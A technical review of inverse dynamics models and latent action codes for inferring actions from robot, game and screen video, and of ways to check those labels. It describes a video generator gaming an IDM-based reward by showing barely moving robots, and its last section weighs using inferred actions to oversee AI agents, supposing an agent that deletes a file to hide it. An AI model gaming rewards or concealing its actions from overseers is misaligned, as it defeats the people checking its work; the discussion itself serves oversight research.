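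The best training label for a robot may be one that reproduces the result of a person's movement at a different pace. The people in the videos moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot. Slowing their movement to the robot's usual speed before generating the videos raised success on the four familiar tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%. At twice the robot's usual speed, success fell to 57.1%.

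None of these tests required much precision or control of force. The robot passed the pouring test if it tilted the bottle over the cup, and the brushing test if the brush reached the marked area, however hard it pressed. RoboTryOn acknowledges that its labels can't capture force and aren't yet accurate enough for jobs such as fitting a part into a tight hole. The system also can't correct a movement beyond the robot's reach.

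It also depends on a fixed camera. The robots' necks and bases never moved in the IDM's training data, so the IDM always predicts that they stay still. If a person wearing a head-mounted camera leaned over a table to reach a cup, the IDM would label the arm movement and leave out the lean.

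## Can labels be learned without recorded actions?

The IDMs described so far learned from recorded actions, and they often failed on movements missing from the recordings. Latent action learning starts from video alone, turning the changes between frames into codes, and later uses a few recorded actions to translate the codes into commands. This works well when the agent causes most of the change between frames, but the codes tend to describe the background if it moves too. Remedies either use recorded actions in the first stage or use other information about the agent in their place.

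### How a code can stand in for an action

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced LAPO (Latent Action Policies), the method that Morin and colleagues later adapted. It trains two networks together. An inverse model $I$ receives two consecutive frames and outputs a code $z_t$, which is a short list of numbers. A forward model $F$ receives only the first frame and the code, and has to rebuild the second frame:

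$$z_t = I(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = F(o_t, z_t), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|^2$$

The inverse model could make the loss zero by copying the whole second frame into the code. To prevent this, Schmidt and Jiang limit how much the code can hold and replace each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list (vector quantisation). Since the forward model already has the first frame, the code only needs to contain what changed. In a maze game where only the player moves, and can go in four directions, the direction is enough to rebuild the next frame and is also the most compact description of the change.

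LAPO then trains a policy to predict the codes, and a small decoder learns from a few labelled steps to translate them into real actions. On the 16 Procgen games, about 200 labelled steps were enough for LAPO to outperform an agent trained by reinforcement learning for 4 million steps. In the game Miner, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the true actions, although the two networks had trained without action labels.

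### Codes compared with inferred actions

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robots in a method called LAPA. Each code is a sequence of four symbols from a vocabulary of eight, which allows $8^4 = 4{,}096$ codes. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict the code from a picture and a written instruction. The researchers then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it on demonstrations with recorded robot commands.

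They compared the codes with pseudo-labels from an ordinary IDM trained on the same demonstrations. The table gives success rates in Language Table, a simulation in which a robot pushes blocks. The last column gives the same model's success rate when it learned from the true actions for all the video.

| Video and recorded demonstrations | No video | IDM's labels | Latent codes | True actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
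| Same tasks in both, 1,000 demonstrations | 15.6% | 44.0% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Demonstrations of only one kind of task, 7,000 | 27.2% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 77.0% |
| Real-robot video, 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 15.6% | 18.0% | 33.6% | 64.8% |

With 7,000 demonstrations, the IDM's labels were about as useful as the codes, and slightly better with unfamiliar objects (60.8% against 54.8%). The codes were clearly better when demonstrations were scarce. In the last row, the IDM was trained on simulated images and then labelled real ones, which is a large distribution shift. LAPA's inverse model avoids this shift because it trains on the video it labels. Even so, the codes achieved only about half the success rate of true actions, and the standard errors in that row are as large as 13 points. Jang and colleagues later compared the two kinds of label on generated robot video and found them about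 equally useful.

LAPA can also learn from video of people, which contains no robot commands. After training on 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects, it succeeded in 34.0% of tests on a real robot arm, while OpenVLA, a model trained on the true actions of a different robot, succeeded in 30.8%. When both models were trained on a larger collection of robot video, LAPA reached the right object more often than OpenVLA (83% against 67%) but did worse at picking objects up, which requires more precise movement, mostly because it closed the gripper too early.

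Some of the codes LAPA learned from human video corresponded to camera movements. Ye and colleagues suggest that these could be useful for tasks such as navigation. But when a robot arm's camera is fixed, no command to the arm can produce the change these codes represent.

### The code records whatever varies most

The training loss explains why camera movements get codes. Suppose that leaving out the agent's movement adds 1 unit of squared error to the rebuilt frame, and leaving out the camera's adds 4. If the code has room for only one of them, training favours recording the camera's movement, because that leaves an error of 1 instead of 4.

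Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, proved this for a simplified model in which both networks are linear. Each observation is a vector, and the next one is

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the change that the agent's action causes and $\varepsilon$ is exogenous change. If neither is correlated with the current observation, the loss becomes

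$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(BD - I)(q + \varepsilon)\|^2$$

The matrix $D$ turns the total change into a code, $B$ turns the code back into a change, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Minimising this loss is the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. A code of $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ directions with the greatest variance. Because $q$ and $\varepsilon$ appear only as a sum, minimising the loss does not favour the agent's part of the change.

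Random sensor noise does little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction, so the ranking of directions by variance stays the same. Other people and moving cameras are worse because their effects, like the agent's, are concentrated in a few directions. In the simulations, the agent's action and the exogenous change each had eight dimensions. The standard deviation of the exogenous change was 0.5 or 2.0 times that of the agent's effect, so its variance was a quarter or four times as large. The table shows what the PCA result implies if the two kinds of change do not overlap.

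| Numbers in the code | Contents at 0.5 | Contents at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half of the action | Half of the exogenous change |
| 8 | All of the action | All of the exogenous change |
| 12 | All of the action, half of the exogenous change | All of the exogenous change, half of the action |
| 16 | All of both | All of both |

At 0.5, a code of eight numbers is ideal. At 2.0, no size works, because the exogenous change fills the first eight places and any code long enough to include the action also includes all of that change. The simulations showed the same pattern. A decoder could still extract the action from a code of 16 numbers, but the policy would first have to learn to predict the whole code, including what bystanders will do next.

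How predictably the people in the video act also matters. If an expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the forward model can predict the result from the first frame, and the code doesn't need to contain the action. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the code contained less information about the action as the expert became more predictable, so they recommend video with more varied behaviour. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, learns most easily from a predictable expert.

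Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring the code to predict the recorded action wherever one was available. With labels for just 1% of the data, the model learned the action even at the higher noise level.

### Video with a moving background

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested the problem on neural networks and images. They used the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run, hop or walk while videos play in the background, the camera shakes and the body changes colour. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four tasks and kept the action labels for 2 to 128 runs per task, at most about 2.5% of the data. Scores are relative to behaviour cloning trained with every label, so a method that scores 1 performed equally well.

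LAPO did worse than cloning the few labelled runs. The researchers then built an improved version, LAOM, with four main changes. It uses frames up to ten steps apart, enlarges the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, predicts a compressed description of the next frame instead of its pixels, and randomly shifts and rotates the images during training. They also removed vector quantisation, which had harmed the codes even with a still background.

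The codes were measured with a linear probe, a simple model trained to recover the true action from the code. The changes improved the codes eightfold by this measure, but at most doubled the performance of the resulting policies, which did only slightly better than cloning the labelled runs. A probe shows whether the code contains the action but not what else it contains, and a code of 8,192 numbers has room for much of the background as well.

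The largest improvement came from using the same labels in the first stage as well as for the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues trained the code to predict the labels, which improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. With 2.5% of the labels, the score reached 0.44. This also made smaller codes practical. Cutting the code to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16% with labels in the first stage and by 63% without them.

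This version also outperformed an ordinary IDM given the same labels and recovered actions more accurately when the background videos were new. The IDM had been trained only on the labelled runs, which contained few backgrounds. However, the IDM's internal representation of each frame left out the background, while both versions of LAOM retained it.

In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled runs came from the same task. The researchers also trained on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth, which is closer to learning from people and then controlling a robot. Labels in the first stage helped again, but the result was no better than cloning the fourth body's labelled runs from scratch. This is the more serious problem for the method, because the actions in existing web video can't be recorded after the fact. Nikulin and colleagues suggest using tracked hand positions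 in place of recorded actions.

### Keeping the background out of the code

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain how the background enters the code. Suppose a person appears behind the robot in the second frame. The forward model does not receive that frame, so the code is its only source of information about the person, and including the person lowers the loss. Lee and colleagues prove that in the linear model the best code depends on the future background whenever it varies in every direction.

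They demonstrated this leak in LAPA's model with pairs of recordings in which different robots make the same movement. They gave the inverse model a first frame of one robot and a second frame of the other. If the code had contained only the movement, the forward model's picture would have shown the first robot in its new position. Instead, the picture resembled the second robot.

Their analysis covers three remedies:

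- An encoder that responds weakly to the background can process the frames first. The average size of the exogenous noise is how often the background changes multiplied by how strongly the encoder responds to the change.
- The code from one version of a scene can be used to rebuild the same movement in another version, such as a different camera view. This favours changes that appear in both versions, but requires matched recordings.
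- The code can be trained to predict something that depends little on the background, such as recorded actions or optical flow.

On a running task from the Distracting Control Suite, ordinary training produced a normalised score of 0.05, and the remedies raised it to between 0.15 and 0.18. Optical flow scored highest, slightly above recorded actions, but the differences between the remedies were small compared with the variation between runs.

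The differences between them were clearer on real robot video. The researchers measured the fraction of the variation in the arm's movement that a linear probe failed to recover from the code, so an error of 1 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

| Training | Error | Background still leaks into the code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | Yes |
| Matched recordings | 0.36 | No |
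| Less sensitive encoder | 0.32 | No |
| Recorded actions | 0.12 | No |

All three remedies stopped the background from leaking into the code, but this did not ensure that the code captured the action. Only recorded actions made the arm's movement easy to recover. No version recovered the hand's rotation or the gripper's opening and closing better than guessing the average, which the researchers attribute to the small scale of the training.

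### Outlining the agent

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, replaced action labels with an outline of the agent. Their method, MaskLAM, uses SAM 2.1, a general model for outlining objects in video. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM marks its pixels in the rest. With $M$ equal to 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{\|M\|_1}\,\big\|M \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

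where $\|M\|_1$ is the number of marked pixels. The networks still receive the whole picture, but describing the background no longer lowers the loss.

The researchers compared MaskLAM with LAPO, with LAOM trained on 128,000 action labels, and with LAOF, which trains the code to predict optical flow. They tested the methods on the Distracting Control Suite, with fewer background videos than Nikulin and colleagues used, and on Distracting Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Scores are relative to the expert's.

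| Method | Control suite, probe error | Control suite, score | Meta-World, probe error | Meta-World, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAOF | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| LAOM with action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MaskLAM | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

On Meta-World, an outline was at least as useful as the action labels. On the control suite, the two methods had similar probe errors, but the policies trained with labels scored much higher. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with labels hold up better when a policy reaches unfamiliar states.

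Optical flow barely helped on the control suite and lowered the score on Meta-World, which conflicts with Lee and colleagues' result. The two groups used flow in different ways, so these results do not settle whether flow can replace labels. But flow also captures camera shake, which moves every pixel.

MaskLAM worked with imperfect masks of the agent. Its probe error stayed below that of LAPO and LAOF when the researchers shrank or expanded the masks by up to three pixels, and it hardly rose when they hid up to 75% of the agent. A more basic limitation is that the agent's actions must be visible on its body. In a first-person game, turning the view moves the whole scene but may leave the player's hands in the same place on screen. In a screen recording, a click may open a new page without changing the cursor. A mask limited to the hands or cursor would exclude the clearest evidence of these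 actions.

MaskLAM also uses recorded actions for its decoder, though on Meta-World it came close to its best score with 2,000 labelled steps. Other systems also keep this last stage. DeFI, described in *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), learns codes from unlabelled video of people and robots, then trains on recorded robot commands. *LAFP* (2026) lists further substitutes for action labels in the first stage, including a robot's own position readings and a skeleton of its body. Like an outline, these identify the agent, but someone still has to supply them.

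### What a code means without recorded actions

An IDM trained on logs learns to output "left" because people pressed left in similar frames. A latent code is not tied to a key or button in this way. Its meaning is the change the forward model makes when it receives the code, which can vary from place to place.

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives an example in which code 1 means left and code 2 means right in one state, and the reverse in another. The forward model can still rebuild every frame perfectly because it also receives the state, but a decoder that receives only the code can't translate it into the correct action.

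Lachapelle then proves that, under certain conditions, each action must get its own code, with the same meaning everywhere. The proof assumes a fixed list of actions, at least as many codes as actions, no random or exogenous change, and a loss that penalizes uncertain codes. It also requires that different actions always have different effects, which rules out the case of the player at the wall, and that these effects vary smoothly with the state.

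The last two conditions concern the behaviour in the video. First, the states in which people take a given action must form one connected region. Within one region, a code can't switch from meaning left to meaning right without a sudden jump in its effect, but it can between separate regions. Second, the regions for any two actions must overlap. If players only open things at doors and only climb at ladders, one code could cover both actions, because the first frame shows which one applies.

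Even when all this holds, the video doesn't determine whether left is code 1 or code 4, but one recorded example of each action is enough to find out. If a code's meaning varies between places, the decoder needs examples from each place. If a code doesn't preserve the action, no number of examples will recover it from the code. Fechner and colleagues found that LAPO failed to produce a useful policy on the control suite with any number of decoder labels they tried.

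Latent models also have trouble with actions that change nothing on screen. If someone presses Cmd+C and the picture stays the same, the forward model can predict the next frame equally well without the keypress as input. Training therefore doesn't push a latent model that uses only those two frames to give the copy a different code from the null action. An IDM trained on logs can at least learn to connect the copy with a later paste.

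Developers also need recorded actions to judge how good the codes are. Nikulin and colleagues chose the settings for LAPO and LAOM by comparing the codes with the true actions for the whole dataset, including the runs they treated as unlabelled. They acknowledge that developers who have only video can't do this, and that there is currently no other way to assess the codes.

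## How can inferred labels be checked and improved?

A labeller can have high overall accuracy and still miss every instance of an action. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, of which 8,000 have no input, 1,990 show walking and 10 show a jump. A labeller that always returns the null action is 80% accurate but never finds an action. A labeller that gets everything right except the jumps is 99.9% accurate.

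### Measures that expose the errors

The simplest remedy is to score each type of action separately. For jumps, recall is the share of real jumps that the labeller found, which is zero here. Precision is the share of reported jumps that were real, so it is low when many of the reported jumps never happened.

Both measures need a rule about timing, and Choi and colleagues' rule was much stricter than Lu and colleagues'. Reporting recall at several tolerances is more informative than choosing one. If a labeller puts every keypress 100 ms late, its recall is zero at a tolerance of 50 ms and 100% at 100 ms. That pattern indicates a constant delay, which developers can remove by shifting the labels. *VeriTouch* does this for a robot. Its IDM infers the arm's position in each frame, and the training data uses the position three frames (0.2 seconds) later as the command. A tolerance can also be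 too generous. If someone clicks five times a second, a tolerance of 100 ms either way accepts a click label at any moment.

For mouse movements, correlation ignores size. If every label is $c$ times the true movement and the movements average zero, the correlation is 1 for any positive $c$, while

$$R^2 = 1 - (c-1)^2$$

Labels three times too large score −3, but labels three times too small score 0.56, which could be mistaken for a moderately good result. Reporting the scale factor $c$ itself is clearer, because anyone who knows it can correct the labels by dividing them by $c$. Choi and colleagues got much the same effect by using a short prefix of true actions.

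A labeller's probabilities need a test of their own. It is calibrated if the labels to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. To measure this, developers sort the labels into groups by probability and compute

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ labels are in group $b$. The labeller in the wall example has an error of zero on the original players, because it assigns "idle" a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. On the new agent it is right 40% of the time, so the error is 0.5. Calibration therefore has to be measured on the people or agents whose video needs labels. Nor is it enough alone. A labeller that always assigns the null action a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated in the opening example.

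Average errors can also be misleading for robots. *VeriTouch* removed parts of its IDM one at a time, measured the errors on real recordings, and had a robot arm carry out the inferred actions.

| Version of the IDM | Average position error | Average gripper error (scale of 0 to 1) | Successful replays out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.5 mm | 0.0088 | 47 |
| Without extra image features | 4.8 mm | 0.0122 | 44 |
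| Without fine spatial detail | 6.1 mm | 0.0087 | 41 |
| Without refinement from neighbouring frames | 5.7 mm | 0.0089 | 40 |
| Without the gripper correction | 6.0 mm | 0.0131 | 37 |

The version with the smallest position error was not the best at the tasks, though a difference of three replays could be chance. The result in the fourth row is more striking. That version had almost the same average errors as the complete model but failed seven more times. Averaging over a whole recording gives every moment equal weight, even the moment when the gripper closes.

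An inverse dynamics model's accuracy can fall much more than task success does. *EVA* counts a prediction as correct only if all 14 joint and gripper values are within set limits. When the researchers replaced one component of their model, this accuracy fell from 98.6% to 77.4%, but success in simulation fell only from 89.5% to 84.3%. Most of the additional errors evidently did not matter for the tasks.

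### Comparing labels with recorded actions

The most direct check is to log some real actions in the setting where the labeller will be used and compare them with the inferred labels. Of the checks described here, only this one can reveal a wrong label when two actions have the same effect.

The main weakness of checking labels against logged inputs is that rare actions need a lot of recording. If a labeller finds all 30 drags in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because a labeller that misses one drag in ten would find all 30 about 4% of the time. If people drag something once every five minutes, recording 30 drags takes two and a half hours. The people who agree to log their inputs may also differ from those in the videos, and generated video has no true actions to log.

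Some online players show their inputs in an overlay on the video, usually a drawing of a game controller on which the pressed buttons light up. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such video and read the actions from the overlays instead of inferring them from the game. Their program first finds the controller by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 controller designs. A model then takes two consecutive frames of the cropped controller and outputs the state of each button and the position of each joystick. They trained this model on 8 million artificial examples, made by drawing controllers with random inputs onto video frames.

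The researchers tested the method on their own recordings of six games, for which they had logged the true inputs. The method got 96% of button states right per frame, and its joystick positions had an $R^2$ of 0.84. The button figure has the weakness described above, because a program that never detected a press would also score 96% on a button that players press in 4% of frames.

Reading an overlay avoids most of the ambiguity in the wall example, because the forward press lights up whether or not the character moves. But Magne and colleagues note that overlays lag slightly behind the real inputs, and that players can change their sensitivity settings or reassign buttons, so the same press can have different effects in different videos.

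Overlays could also help test ordinary IDMs on found video, which usually has no input log. A developer could hide the overlay, have the IDM label the video, and compare its labels with the inputs read from the overlay. Magne and colleagues did not run this test, although they did hide the overlays when training their policy so that it could not read the inputs from them. Players who display their inputs may not be typical, since the practice began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible.

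### Replaying the labels

When no action log exists, developers can carry out the inferred actions and check whether they produce the recorded result. *VeriTouch* did this with ten real recordings of each of five tasks, after positioning the objects to match the first frame of each recording. Actions from its IDM succeeded in 94% of replays, compared with 84% for EVA's IDM and 74% for DreamGen's.

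Checking inferred actions by replaying them requires starting from the same state as the original recording. A developer with the game's save file can restore that state, but videos recorded by other people rarely come with one. Even from the same state, random events may unfold differently, and one early error can make the rest of the replay diverge from the video.

When the video is generated, a replay may fail because the video is flawed. *PoseDiff* (2025) generates videos from 50 starting states for each of five simulated tasks, but counts only the videos that show the task done plausibly. This isolates the IDM's performance, but it also makes the score higher than a user of the whole system should expect, since that user would also get the bad videos.

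*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replays inferred actions in a simulator that contains only the robot, so the scene doesn't have to be recreated. A small classifier then compares the robot's movement in the simulation with its movement in the generated video. The classifier learned from videos of real demonstrations paired with replays of their true actions. For mismatched examples, the researchers used replays of a different part of the same demonstration or of another demonstration of the same skill, so nobody had to label the pairs by hand.

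In a test of the method, 27 of 400 generated samples had good video but wrong inferred actions. The filter rejected 19 of the 27. A general model that judged only whether the video was physically plausible rejected one, which is unsurprising because nothing was wrong with the videos.

A simulator without objects can't reliably check labels for actions that involve contact. In the earlier example, a robot finger needs a target 5 mm beyond the surface of a cup to squeeze it. With no cup in the way, the simulated finger would travel the extra 5 mm, so the correct label would match the video slightly worse than a label with no squeeze.

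### Predicting the change from the label

Inferred labels can also be checked with a forward model, which is easier than replay because it needs no access to the environment once the model exists. If the frame the model predicts from the inferred action differs from the real next frame, the label is suspect.

Liu, Chen and Li (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Unsupervised Policy Cloning from Ensemble Self-Supervised Labeled Videos*, used this test to train a labeller rather than to filter its output. As in LAPO, the labeller encodes the change between two frames, and the code has to help a forward model predict the second frame. The labeller also learns to identify the true actions in the agent's own play, which ties the codes to real buttons. With 100,000 steps of play in each Procgen game, the resulting policies beat five other methods in 12 of the 16 games. That result supports the training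 method as a whole, but does not measure how many wrong labels the forward model would catch.

When the two models disagree, the forward model may be the one that is wrong. *World Action Verifier* (2026) compares the two in a simplified linear setting. A forward model that predicts a whole scene needs $d_s + d_a$ inputs, for the scene and the action. An inverse model that uses only the agent's own state, before and after, needs $2d_z$. If 500 numbers describe the scene and 7 each describe the action and the robot's own state, the forward model needs 507 inputs and the inverse model needs 14. With 600 labelled examples, the forward model's estimates would be unstable, while the inverse model would have plenty of data. Uncontrolled changes in the scene widen the gap. The paper therefore uses inverse models to check forward models. Using forward models to check inverse models works least well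 for large, busy scenes with few labels, where labellers are often most needed.

Neither replay nor a forward model can separate two actions with the same visible effect. Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ lead to every possible next frame with equal probability:

$$p(o' \mid s, a) = p(o' \mid s, b) \quad \text{for every } o'$$

Any score based on comparing the predicted or replayed frames with the real ones then has the same distribution for both actions. At the wall, replaying either "idle" or "forward" would reproduce the recording exactly. All the labels for the new agent would pass both checks, even though 60% of them would be wrong.

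A forward model can show that more than one action fits the same frames if it tests every available action, not only the inferred one. When "idle" and "forward" both predict the next frame perfectly, the frames don't determine the label, and developers can mark it as ambiguous. Replaying a longer stretch can sometimes show which action was taken. If a labeller has missed a Cmd+C, the next frame in the replay will look right, but a later Cmd+V will paste the wrong text.

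### Asking several labellers

Another option is to train several IDMs and distrust the labels on which they disagree. If three IDMs each err on 10% of steps independently, all three are wrong on only 0.1%. But IDMs trained on the same recordings learn from the same players' habits and have the same gaps in their data, so their errors are not independent. Three IDMs trained on recordings of the original players would all return "idle" at the wall, and their agreement would not be further evidence that the label is correct.

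Methods that rely on different evidence are less likely to share errors. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* combines two such methods in its wrist correction, although it applies the correction everywhere, not just where the two methods disagree.

There seems to be almost no published research on whether disagreement between IDMs predicts wrong labels. (The "ensemble" in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper is a set of training tasks for one labeller.) Filtering labels by an IDM's own confidence seems almost as unstudied, so the case for using either disagreement or confidence rests mainly on general reasoning about classifiers.

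### What filtering throws away

Confidence filtering keeps only the labels to which the IDM assigns a high enough probability. The made-up labeller described earlier was very accurate in open play but only 55% accurate in menus. If its probabilities reflect this, a threshold of 0.9 removes nearly all the menu steps. The accuracy of the remaining labels rises from 90.6% to about 99.5%, but a policy trained on them has almost no examples of crafting. Reporting how much of each action type a filter removes would make this loss visible. The filter also keeps the wrong "idle" labels at the wall, because the IDM assigns them high probabilities. The uncertain steps can be more useful as a guide to what to record next, since a few hours of logged menu use would help more than deleting the menu steps.

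Magne and colleagues instead kept only the stretches of video, about 55% of the total, in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because their model otherwise chose the null action too often. The filter probably also removed many examples of players sensibly waiting.

The closest thing to a test of confidence filtering is the evaluation of *RoboCurate*'s classifier, which scores how well a video matches the replay of its labels. The researchers tested it on 400 matched and 100 mismatched pairs, all made from real demonstrations. The precision they report at each level of recall implies the following trade-off.

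| Matched pairs kept | Mismatched pairs removed |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 25% |
| 75% | about 58% |
| 50% | about 83% |
| 25% | about 95% |

Removing most of the mismatches therefore also removes a good deal of correct data. More video could replace the lost pairs if they were a random sample, but not if they were mostly fast or partly hidden movements, because the same filter would remove those from the new video too. Real labelling errors may be easier or harder to detect than these artificial mismatches.

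Filtering still improved the policies. Kim and colleagues trained policies on real and generated data, then fine-tuned them on 24 simulated tasks. With 300 demonstrations per task, average success was 22.7% without filtering, 24.2% after removing implausible videos, and 29.3% after also removing mismatched labels. Two other filters that judged only the video barely helped, reaching 22.8% and 23.0%. But with 1,000 demonstrations per task, the full filter raised success only from 34.0% to 34.6%, so enough good demonstrations may make up for many bad labels.

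Stricter filtering raised the success rate at every threshold tested, from 25.2% at a threshold of 0.10 to 29.3% at 0.50. The experiment did not include higher thresholds, so it does not show where the loss of data starts to outweigh the gain in accuracy. The training schedule also reduced the effect of discarding data, because the policy trained on all the generated data for the first 50,000 steps and on only the filtered data for the last 10,000.

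Generating several candidates is another way to limit the loss. For tests on real robots, Kim and colleagues made four videos for each example and kept the one that best matched its replayed labels. A difficult scene then stays in the dataset if at least one of the four videos is acceptable. On one humanoid robot, average success rose from 27.8% with a single unchecked video to 38.9% with the best of four. This method works only for generated video, because a real recording can't be made again.

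### Screening the video before labelling it

*VeriTouch* generates both two-camera video and readings from touch sensors on the robot's two fingertips, and screens them before its IDM infers any actions. One model checks the video against seven criteria, such as whether solid objects pass through each other and whether an object's movement follows from what the gripper does. Three further tests check that contact begins and ends at the same times in the touch readings as in the video, that the readings resemble those of real sensors, and that the force suits the task.

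The researchers added equal numbers of generated and real demonstrations for five tasks, including picking up an egg and pressing a charger into a socket. Four policy models had an average success rate on a real robot of 19.4% with real data alone, 22.9% with unscreened generated data and 33.8% with screened data. In a separate comparison using one of the policies, the success rate was 33.3% without screening, 43.3% after screening only the video and 51.7% after screening touch as well.

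These gains came from imperfect judges. The video judge agreed with people on 75% of individual criteria. The touch tests accepted 93% of valid samples, but their reported precision implies that they also accepted about 35% of deliberately corrupted ones.

The screening doesn't check the labels. If a good video passes but the IDM infers the wrong actions from it, those actions enter the training data, as they would have in 26 of *RoboCurate*'s 27 cases with the plausibility judge. The IDM doesn't receive the touch readings, so some of the benefit of the touch tests probably came from giving the policy better touch data rather than better action labels.

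Screening only the video helped much more in *VeriTouch* than in *RoboCurate*, perhaps because *VeriTouch* trained its judge on about 950 examples of robot video, while the two filters that barely helped in *RoboCurate* were general ones. The generated videos may also have caused more errors than the IDM in *VeriTouch* but fewer in *RoboCurate*. A developer can find out which causes more errors by inspecting a few hundred samples by hand, as Kim and colleagues did.

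### Training the video generator to suit the labeller

*EVA* changes the generator instead of discarding its output. A frozen IDM infers commands from each generated video, and the generator receives the reward

$$R = -\big(\lambda_j P_{\text{jerk}} + \lambda_\alpha P_{\text{acceleration}} + \lambda_v P_{\text{speed limit}} + \lambda_a P_{\text{acceleration limit}}\big)$$

The first two terms penalize abrupt movement, and the other two penalize commands that exceed the robot's limits. Each $\lambda$ is the weight of one penalty. Across 21 simulated tasks, this training raised the success rate from 45.8% to 52.3%. People who compared the videos without knowing their source found the robot's movement plausible in 91.4% of them, up from 70.5%.

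Smoothing the inferred commands afterwards did not improve success on three tasks, which went from 53.0% to 51.7%, while the retrained generator reached 65.0%. Choosing the best of four videos by the same reward was nearly as good, at 63.3%, but required generating four videos for every plan. A jerky command often reflects a distorted arm in the video, and smoothing the command doesn't recover the movement the video should have shown.

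The generator can exploit this reward. A video in which the robot stays still gets the highest possible score, because every penalty is zero. After prolonged training, some high-scoring videos showed a robot that barely moved, touched objects incorrectly or had an unrealistic shape. The first two failures don't require a labelling error, because the IDM may correctly infer smooth commands that fail to do the task. The third probably does, because the IDM returned smooth commands even though no real command corresponds to an arm that bends where it has no joint.

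To limit this, *EVA* penalises the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. The researchers also watched videos from a separate validation set and stopped training when the robot's appearance and progress on the task had largely stopped improving. Both measures depend on something other than the IDM's output.

They then tested whether the improvement was specific to the IDM that supplied the reward. A second IDM with a different type of network inferred actions from the same generators' videos. Success rose by 6.2 percentage points with the second IDM and 6.5 with the first, so most of the gain did not come from exploiting the first IDM's peculiarities. But both IDMs learned from the same demonstrations and could share errors that the generator had learned to exploit. The test also used the generator from before the visible decline, so it doesn't show how the second IDM would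 have performed on later videos.

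## Can an overseer rely on inferred actions to say what an agent did and why?

Suppose an AI agent spends an afternoon tidying a company's shared folder, and a contract disappears. The screen recording shows the file in one frame and a gap in the next. To find out what happened, the company has to answer four questions:

1. Which input did the computer receive?
2. Who or what sent it?
3. What did it cause?
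4. What was the sender trying to achieve?

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) addresses only which action was taken. If a contract disappears from an agent's desktop, the IDM might output "the Delete key". But a colleague with remote access to the same desktop could have pressed that key. Or the agent could have pressed it with another file selected, while a synchronisation program removed the contract at the same moment. If the agent did delete the contract, it may have followed an instruction, mistaken the file for a duplicate, or wanted to hide it.

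An IDM outputs a probability for each possible action but doesn't identify who took it. Labelling rarely requires that information, because most training recordings show one person using one computer. The effect of an input also needs its own description. Pressing Delete, for example, can remove a letter, an email or a folder, depending on what the user has selected. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) gives each on-screen action one label for its function and another for its consequence. Dropping a file into a folder has the function "drag" and the consequence "move".

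A search found no published systems that use an IDM to oversee AI agents, so the case for or against doing so rests on evidence from labelling. The closest example is *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, which uses an IDM to evaluate generated game video. Other projects infer what people did from recordings of their screens. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) does this to recommend better ways of working, and describes an earlier system, Sharingan, that labels actions in desktop video without access to the programs in use.

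### How misattribution becomes systematic

An IDM's errors depend on what the frames show and on who supplied the training data, so it can repeat the same misattribution in every session.

When several actions fit the frames, the IDM predicts the one that people in its training data usually took. For example, a dialog box might ask whether a program may use the camera. Enter grants permission and Escape refuses it, but the screen looks the same after either key. If people in the training data refused 95% of these requests, the IDM will label every response as a refusal, including those where an agent granted permission.

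The list of possible labels can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues' IDM must label every step as one of six actions, so if an agent runs a command in a background program, the label will probably be "wait".

An IDM can also attribute other people's changes to the agent. Suppose that in the training recordings, the user had deleted 99 of every 100 paragraphs that vanished. The IDM then labels video of a document that an agent shares with three colleagues, and all four delete paragraphs equally often. If the frames don't show whose cursor was in a deleted paragraph, the IDM will still assign a probability of 0.99 to a deletion by the agent, even though colleagues made three in four of the deletions.

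Inferred records tend to omit slips. An agent might type a payment of 10,000 dollars and correct it to 1,000 before the next frame, in which case the record contains only the correct amount. More frames would help, but a labeller that uses its most confident labels as evidence for the rest, as Standard Intelligence's does, may still output the usual sequence of actions instead of the one that occurred. Leaving out slips does little harm in training data, but in an investigation an earlier slip could be the best evidence that a later, more serious error was also an accident.

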